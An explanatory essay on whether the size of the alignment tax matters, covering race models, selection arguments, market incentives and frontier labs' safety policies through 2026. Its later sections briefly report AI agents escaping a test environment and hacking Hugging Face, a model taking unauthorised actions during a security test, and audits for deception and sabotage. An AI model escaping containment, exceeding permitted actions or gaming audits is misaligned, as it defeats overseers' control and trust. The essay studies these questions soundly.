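# Whether the size of the alignment tax matters when AI labs race and when they are regulated

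## The alignment tax and the first model of an AI race, 2013 to 2016

The alignment tax is the extra time, money or capability that a developer gives up by building an aligned AI system instead of an equally useful unaligned one. An aligned system reliably tries to do what people want of it. Despite the name, nobody collects this tax, and a less careful developer can avoid it by skipping the alignment work. This matters to the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because each has rivals that might skip the work and get ahead.

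Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase back to at least August 2019, when the computer scientist Paul Christiano used it in a talk and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, where much of the debate takes place, describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system. If it is at its maximum, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Most people expect a tax somewhere in between.

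In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the system can do, compared with an unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, including researchers' hours, computing power, and pay for the people who rate the system's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a trained but unaligned model into one aligned enough to release.

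Leike's rough estimates of the alignment tax are for the first generation of chatbots. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, cost perhaps 5 to 20% as much to develop as its base model, GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of Leike's post OpenAI could do it in about three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect that trend to continue by itself, because more capable models would at some point need new alignment techniques.

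Leike suggested converting performance taxes into computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computation to match the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike also gave an example in which the model needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and put the tax at 40%. A commenter on the forum post *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out that the tax should be 30%, because the total computation is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.3 times the original.

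Technical papers now often define the tax more narrowly. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which is about safety training for reasoning models, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after that training. Whether performance drops depends on the training method and the test, and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring the loss instead of assuming one. The narrow definition leaves out money and delay, which matter at least as much to a lab in a race.

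Christiano saw two ways of dealing with the tax, as LessWrong summarises them. Companies and governments can find the will to pay it, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing to pay. People disagree about whether reducing it would be enough. Some think labs will pay once the tax is small enough, while others think competition will drive labs to avoid even a small tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work), describes actors who rationally dismantle their safeguards because they see coming second as an infinite loss. A third group thinks the size of the tax matters little once a rule binds every lab, since a tax that all competitors pay gives none of them an advantage.

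Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant taxes unless somebody enforces universal standards. Even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. But a monopolist would also dislike a high tax, because every day of delay costs it revenue. A lab could conceivably accept a much higher tax on AI systems it uses for its own alignment research, since that work doesn't have to compete in a market. If the computation for that research would otherwise come to 1% of the cost of developing the lab's next system, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%.

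### The race model

The first formal model of the problem predates the term "alignment tax". *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

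A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins as long as there is no disaster, while at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team draws its capability at random from the range 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so skimping on safety is unlikely to change who wins, but when µ is small it easily can.

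Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing only its own. Teams can reach it through a race to the bottom, in which each cuts its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The equilibrium they reach depends on what they know.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds ε of disaster risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1.

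If each team knows its own capability *x* and nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

If every team has full information, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* exceeds it.

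The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues was that knowledge makes things worse. The danger is always lowest when nobody knows anything. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. (Between the other two cases the order can flip: when enmity and µ are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.)

### Putting the tax into the model

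In these formulas full safety always lowers a team's score by exactly one unit, so the tax has no symbol of its own. The following rescaling, which is not in the paper, adds one. If full safety instead lowers the score by τ, a team's score is *c* − τ*s*. Dividing by τ gives back the original game, with µ now equal to the capability range divided by τ, so a smaller tax has the same effect as a larger µ. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk falls as µ rises in all three information cases, and that near µ = 0 the only equilibrium is no safety. The size of the tax therefore matters a good deal in this model, since teams skip safety entirely when the tax is very large and choose more of it when the tax is small.

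With public information, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*τ, up to a maximum of 1. The leader accepts the full alignment tax only if its lead is at least *e*τ.

For example, a leader might be two months ahead, with enmity of 0.5. If full safety takes six months, the leader chooses *s* = 2/(0.5 × 6) = 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster. If full safety takes three months, the formula gives 4/3, which is above the maximum of 1, so the leader chooses full safety and the risk disappears.

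The leader spends four months on safety under the six-month tax, and would spend the same under a nine-month or twelve-month tax. The time it spends equals its lead divided by the enmity, lead/*e*, and the tax determines how much safety that time produces. The leader can spend longer than its lead because the runner-up is careful too. Under the six-month tax, the runner-up could win only by dropping to a safety level of 1/3, and at this enmity it does no better that way than by letting the leader finish. At *e* = 1, a leader with a two-month lead spends only two months on safety. Some people now talk about real labs in a similar way. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considers a front-runner with a six-month lead, or two labs with a joint two-month lead, and treats the lead as the time they have for alignment research before a less careful competitor overtakes them.

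The formula also allows for the view that competition eliminates anything that slows a lab down. In a dead heat the lead is zero, so *s* is zero for any tax above zero. With a lead of one week and full enmity, a lab does all the alignment work only if that work delays it by a week or less. How small the tax must be therefore depends on how close the race is, and research that halves the tax may achieve a lot or very little.

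The overall risk of disaster is the average risk over all the leads that chance might produce. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues at full enmity (*e* = 1), with a tax equal to two thirds of the capability range (µ = 1.5) and with half that tax (µ = 3).

| What teams know | Two teams, larger tax | Two teams, half the tax | Five teams, larger tax | Five teams, half the tax |
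| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% | 54% |

Halving the tax reduces the risk whatever the teams know about each other's capabilities, but by different amounts. With no information, every team takes full safety precautions once the tax is below a threshold, which is half the capability range for two teams at full enmity. With public information there is no such threshold, because two teams sometimes happen to be almost equally capable. The remaining risk then falls roughly in proportion to the tax, whereas with private information and two teams it falls with the square of the tax. Adding teams cancels much of the gain. With no information, five teams facing the smaller tax are in more danger than two teams facing the larger one. With private or public information,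 the danger is about the same.

Reducing enmity between teams also lowers risk. In the no-information and public cases, only the product of *e* and τ matters, so halving the enmity lowers risk exactly as much as halving the tax. With private information, halving the enmity helps less. For two teams at the larger tax, it cuts risk from 50% to 33%, while halving the tax cuts it to 15%. Armstrong and colleagues saw µ as mostly a fact about the technology, and thought little could be done about it beyond steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. They thought more could be done to reduce enmity, by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

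The most capable team wins in all three cases, so the race reduces safety without changing the winner. With no information, all teams cut safety by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. With private information, the stronger team still gets the higher score, and with public information, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. If every team had to choose *s* = 1, each would lose τ from its score and the same team would win, with no risk of disaster. This holds for a tax of any size, and it is the intuition behind rules that bind all labs.

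### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues called the model simple and noted that it could be extended to include unequal enmities, fuzzy information or a process that unfolds over time. In the version *AI and Society* published three years later, they made their practical advice conditional on the results holding in more realistic models (Armstrong et al., 2016).

Three simplifications affect what the model implies about size. Cost is linear: the last tenth of safety costs as much as the first. If the early precautions are cheap and the late ones expensive, a leader on a fixed budget gets further than the formula suggests, and the headline figure for full safety overstates the problem. Risk is also known, so every team agrees that skimping by a tenth adds a tenth to the chance of disaster. A team that thinks its shortcuts are harmless will take them in situations where the formulas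 predict caution. (The model also has no place for a negative tax, where alignment makes the product more valuable.)

The most important simplification is probably that teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, from a full pause to top speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. The firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of the safety research. If that risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, but an arrangement in which the leader stops and waits can hold without outside enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

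Faster safety research shortens the wait, so it acts roughly like a smaller time tax. Fudenberg and Koh find that it favours restraint but never guarantees it. Even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains an equilibrium if the danger is low enough. Their finding on information is nearly the opposite of the 2013 one. When firms can hide their internal progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This reason for openness cannot appear in a one-shot game, where no player can respond to another's moves.

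*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) keeps the single choice but has firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend a larger share on speed. Past a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. This agrees with the five-team columns above and suggests that the harm from adding competitors does not depend on the particular form of the 2013 model.

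### A behavioural test

All of this assumes that people behave somewhat as the equilibrium predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a related game on paid online volunteers. Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20% chance of ending each round.

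Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners then risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Losers faced no such risk, unlike in the 2013 model, where a disaster hits everybody. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

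Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play Safe more often under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that a person's general appetite for risk would predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that behaviour did not match their original theory, and participants in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

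The more interesting findings came from exploring the data afterwards, so they deserve less confidence. People copied their rivals. In the paper's main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the other player had just chosen it. In a separate regression, of the type preregistered for testing risk appetite, the odds rose by only about a third, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The paper's title refers to a second pattern, that people took more risk when behind, but the evidence for it is weaker. It appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the estimate is that they took less risk when behind.

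The copying would be expected if a race to the bottom works by imitation, and it slightly weakens the case for a small tax, because one careless lab could lead others to skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. But the experiment doesn't show how much the size of the tax matters, because the speed advantage was 1.5 to 1 in every group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reran the game with AI language models as the players, in races of two to five, and kept the same advantage. The models could often recite the rules while losing track of the state of the race, so it is unclear how much their choices reflect strategy. A direct test of the tax's size would hold the risk fixed and compare, say, a speed advantage of 1.1 to 1 with one of 1.5 to 1.

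## The argument from natural selection and the reply that alignment sells, 2022 to 2026

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues at length that if AI systems built without the alignment tax spread faster than systems built with it, they will eventually do most of the world's AI work, whatever their developers wanted. Unlike the race models, this argument doesn't depend on each lab weighing the tax against its chance of winning.

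Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, so web browsers can meet them too. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

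AI development seems to meet the conditions for natural selection too. Companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, so developers will build many kinds of systems. They make new systems by adapting old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data, and even a partial resemblance counts as retention. Customers adopt some systems more than others, and competitors imitate the successful ones.

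The more contested step is that competition will favour systems with fewer constraints. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is useful. It will therefore tend to do better, and others will copy it. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread most to be "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at other people's expense, whether or not they intend it to.

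Hendrycks cites the history of the field as evidence that this has already begun. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later deep-learning systems are more capable and versatile, but their developers understand much less about how the systems reach their answers. Developers gave up a useful safety property for an enormous gain in performance, which is weak evidence about whether they would drop a precaution that lowers performance by 1%.

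Hendrycks proposes several remedies and expects each to have flaws. Developers can train AI systems on better objectives, perhaps including a simulated "moral parliament" in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what the system should do. They can also give systems something like a conscience and build tools to inspect their internal workings. Institutions, including regulators and coalitions of AIs, can restrain the systems that remain dangerous. The developers' remedies cost money or reduce performance, so competitive pressure discourages them as it does other precautions. Coordination could reduce that pressure, and Hendrycks accepts that enough worldwide coordination could stop natural selection from operating.

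### What a smaller tax buys

Hendrycks doesn't put a number on the tax, so the following example is invented. Suppose that in each generation careful systems spread at (1 − *c*) times the rate of careless ones, where *c* is the alignment tax expressed as lost growth. After *t* generations, the ratio of careful to careless systems is (1 − *c*)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting value.

| Tax (*c*) | Generations for the ratio to halve | Generations to go from 99% careful to 1% careful |
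| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | about 7 | about 87 |
| 1% | about 69 | about 914 |
| 0.1% | about 693 | about 9,200 |

Cutting the alignment tax to a tenth means careless systems need roughly ten times as long to take over, but they still do. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, a leader that is far enough ahead takes full safety precautions when the tax is small.

How much the extra time helps depends on how long a generation lasts. If a new model comes out every three months, 69 generations take about 17 years, which might be long enough to find a method with a lower alignment tax or pass a law. But Hendrycks also considers AIs that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and at a hundred times an hour, 69 generations take about 41 minutes.

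Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced selection of this kind with real language models. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents attempted an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of a profitable survivor's.

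In one market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly a word or part of a word) they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. By the end, their instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The agents never learned the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. In a comparison group with random replacement and no payments, accuracy rose to 67%, but that change was not statistically significant.

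So selection can remove a valuable trait in a couple of dozen rounds if the trait is costly and nobody pays for it. But the experiment doesn't test a small tax. An average agent at the start of the token market wrote 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and would have gone bankrupt in the fifth. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which the market prices both accuracy and tokens. Researchers could then vary the two prices to see when accuracy survives, which would come closer to testing whether the size of the tax matters.

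### Breeders and wild animals

The two markets produced opposite results because the researchers chose different prices. People also decide much of what spreads in the real world. Hammond and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators affect which models people use, ban or copy.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) build their critique of Hendrycks on this point in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek and obedient dogs. They argue that selfishness is typical of blind selection, where no intelligent agent picks the winners. AI systems are closer to domesticated animals, because people control their reproduction by deciding which models to develop further, release or abandon. They agree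 that the danger would be grave if AIs began copying themselves without supervision, or "going feral".

Boudry and Friederich also point out that competitive industries can become safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and passengers avoid airlines they distrust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. But Boudry and Friederich credit regulation and liability law as well as customers, so these cases don't show that a market alone would make an industry safer.

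To include such pressures in the illustration, suppose customers, courts and regulators together slow the spread of careless systems by 5% a generation. With a 1% alignment tax, careful systems then spread faster than careless ones, and the ratio of careful to careless systems doubles about every 17 generations. With a 10% tax, careful systems still lose, and the ratio halves about every 13 generations. The size of the tax matters again because careful systems gain ground only if the tax is smaller than the penalty for avoiding it.

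The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with domestication is too reassuring. They argue that where anybody can download and modify a model, many people shape what spreads, and markets may reward quick release over safety. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that selection by many people is still breeding, since medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. Boudry also argues that if companies select AI systems for addictiveness, the harm comes from human motives, as it does with cigarettes.

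Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument is a fair answer to the claim that markets will breed AIs with a drive to dominate. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the alignment tax, because a company that deliberately selects for speed will drop slow alignment work, the same result as under blind selection. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

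Breeders also have to see a fault before they can select against it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Hendrycks compares this with Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly during emissions tests but polluted more on the road, so regulators who wanted low emissions ended up rewarding cars for passing the test.

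### When the tax is negative

Everything so far assumes that alignment is a competitive disadvantage overall. If it makes a system more attractive overall, *c* is negative and competition causes aligned systems to spread.

In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Customers could therefore get better answers from a model less than a hundredth the size. The training also had an alignment tax, since it lowered scores on some standard language tests, so whether it made the model better or worse depended on the measure.

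Anthropic's researchers reported a similar result that year. Their training for helpful and harmless behaviour improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models below about 10 billion parameters. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum essay from 2024, quotes this result and argues that researchers should look for more methods like it. Every leading lab had adopted RLHF to some degree, probably because it needed to in order to compete rather than out of concern about catastrophe. The essay's ideal is a technique that eliminates the risk of extinction and improves performance so much that no developer could compete without it.

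Commenters on the essay raised objections that seem largely right. The first is that raw GPT-3 is the wrong baseline. It was a poor assistant, but a lab that wants to avoid the alignment tax can use RLHF to make its model helpful and skip the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. One commenter doubted that skipping that training would hurt capabilities at all, and noted that customers often complain about refusals. Compared with such a model, a fully aligned one may still carry an alignment tax.

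Another objection was that if a lab can improve its model more cheaply by some other method, spending on alignment still sets it back, even if the alignment work improves the model a little. The essay's writers replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. A third commenter observed that alignment work could make today's systems more useful on average while the easiest route to a very powerful AI remained dangerous.

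Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues more broadly that competition has helped, because the pressure to release new models has also given labs strong reasons to build better alignment tools. One such tool, Petri, is an AI auditor that holds realistic conversations with another model to try to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, welcomed having a measure that the lab could steadily improve. Misalignment scores fell substantially during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

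This is useful evidence against the idea that competition must make every new model less aligned, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Rinehart says xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is "a different story altogether", yet it competes in much the same market. A lab that trains against a score may also partly be learning how to pass the audit, as Volkswagen did. Rinehart doesn't treat the matter as settled, and warns that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability.

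### Who pays for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assesses the case for market pressure by modelling one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the supplier suffers no direct loss. The supplier and the firms can all spend money on safety training. The supplier invests first, then negotiates its fees, and the firms decide how much more to invest before they compete for customers.

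Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. For example, Tsoy's profit formula can be applied to two firms whose products are partial substitutes (γ = 0.5 in the model) and whose unit costs are 40% of the highest price any customer would pay. If one firm cuts its accident costs enough to lower its unit costs to 30% of that price, its profit rises by 49%, before the cost of the safety work and any flat fee to the supplier. The other firm's profit falls by 11%. The first firm ignores its rival's loss, so it invests more than the two would choose together.

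The supplier, however, may invest too little in safety. Safety work on the underlying model benefits every firm that uses it, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through fees. This is a problem for the optimistic view, because frontier labs are in the supplier's position when they sell access to their models. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

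Tsoy also assumes that more safety investment never makes the model less useful, so the tax here is purely financial. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

Much of the dispute is about that exclusion. Some safety is part of what the customer is buying. A chatbot that invents a refund policy causes trouble for the firm using it, and the firm can switch to a better one. Other safety work prevents harm that would fall on everyone, perhaps years later. A customer whose AI agent works well today has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance that some future version escapes human control, since most of the benefit would go to other people. Hendrycks compares this with successful companies that pollute.

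A lab can supply only the kind of safety that customers notice. Suppose this kind makes a system spread 5% faster each generation, while the other kind slows it by 1%. A system with both kinds spreads about 4% faster than a system with neither, so alignment as a whole has a negative tax. But a system with only the noticeable kind spreads faster still, and the ratio of fully safe systems to partly safe ones halves every 69 generations.

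The boundary between the two can move. A serious accident could make customers care about a danger they had ignored, and published audit scores could let them compare models on behaviour they would never see in ordinary use. Customers would still have to care about the scores, which can include only the failures that auditors manage to provoke.

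## Lab leaders' race to the top and what labs have paid voluntarily, 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a careful lab can pressure careless ones by example, and calls this a race to the top. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), competitors can use a safety technique once a lab publishes it, and a lab known for a responsible practice attracts people who care about that practice. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for such a reason to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

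Publishing a technique lowers the alignment tax for rivals, because somebody else has already paid for the research. Recruits give a lab a reason to accept the tax, since a lab that skips the practice loses staff. Both effects could persuade a lab to adopt a precaution with a small tax, but only the loss of many recruits would outweigh a delay of several months.

Amodei's evidence about recruits comes from Anthropic's hiring, and candidates have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known to value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that rivals could therefore be misled about what recruits care about, but thinks the effect is usually good.

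Amodei concedes a more serious problem, which is that a lab has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Mowshowitz believes that even the best lab's safety practices are inadequate. If so, the gains in safety don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence, especially since Amodei accepts that a lab can exert some of this influence from second place. Amodei argues that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but this is hard to check because it depends on how the other labs would have behaved if Anthropic did not exist.

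### Pledges under competition

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The promise did not depend on what other labs did, so Anthropic had in effect agreed to accept the alignment tax, whatever its size.

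Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy two and a half years later and found some support for the race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies had built filters against bioweapons requests, much like Anthropic's. California, New York and the EU had begun to require labs to publish such frameworks. This is probably the best evidence that one lab's example can spread, although the frameworks and filters were fairly cheap and the other labs might have adopted some of them anyway.

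The filters are separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check what goes into and comes out of the main model. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 as part of a stricter set of safeguards, at what it describes as "reasonable costs". Amodei has put the cost of the classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Strictly speaking, this is a cost of preventing misuse, because the filters stop people from using the model to do harm and do little to change the model's own goals. Anthropic also paid it out of its profit margins, whereas Leike's warning about a 10% tax concerned a drop in performance, which customers would notice and could avoid by switching to another model.

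The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another lab releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other lab's.

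The clause's rationale is that safeguards prevent less harm once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere. So a rival's carelessness can make a precaution seem less worthwhile even if the tax it imposes has not changed. The last condition should prevent a complete race to the bottom, since OpenAI has to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor it is responding to. But if every lab had such a clause, one reckless lab could still let all the others weaken their safeguards to just above its level. A smaller tax would help here because labs would have less reason to weaken their safeguards.

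OpenAI published the updated framework shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Testing time is an easy part of the alignment tax to cut because customers cannot see how long a lab spent on testing. But it is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI gave up any safety. Its framework relies on automated tests, with slower expert investigations where needed, and automation can shorten a review without making it worse.

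In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own account, Anthropic also mentioned a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It added that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that it was not currently possible to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

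Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, replaces the old promise with three conditional ones. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
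- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

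The first promise is close to what the 2013 race model predicts for a leader at full enmity, which does only as much safety work as its lead allows. A smaller alignment tax would let Anthropic finish more of that work before the promise lapses. The second promise is a private version of a common rule, and the third limits what Anthropic will sacrifice to keep up in the race to the top.

Anthropic therefore kept paying for the filters but withdrew a promise that might have made it lose the race. This fits the view that labs accept small alignment taxes and avoid large ones. But Anthropic acknowledges that when it rewrote the policy, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals went ahead. The revision is evidence of how large a tax Anthropic expected to find unacceptable, and the unclear thresholds and the politics may also have influenced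 the decision.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. This distrust could make restraint harder for everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, what firms expect of each other can determine whether they race.

### The summer of 2026

Both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026 after accidents. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security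 test by a British government institute. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

These pauses count against the idea that competition eliminates every precaution that slows a lab down. They are weaker evidence of how much a lab would slow down without a public scare. The two companies also stopped at around the same time, so neither fell as far behind the other as it would have by stopping alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

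Many lab employees agreed that the difficulty was stopping alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

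Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all cooperated. The employees' testimony is valuable because they know this pressure at first hand, and some of them run the labs. But the pressure also gives them a convenient reason to carry on. They also did not say how much slowing down would be too much, and a lab that could not survive pausing alone for a year might easily survive pausing for a week.

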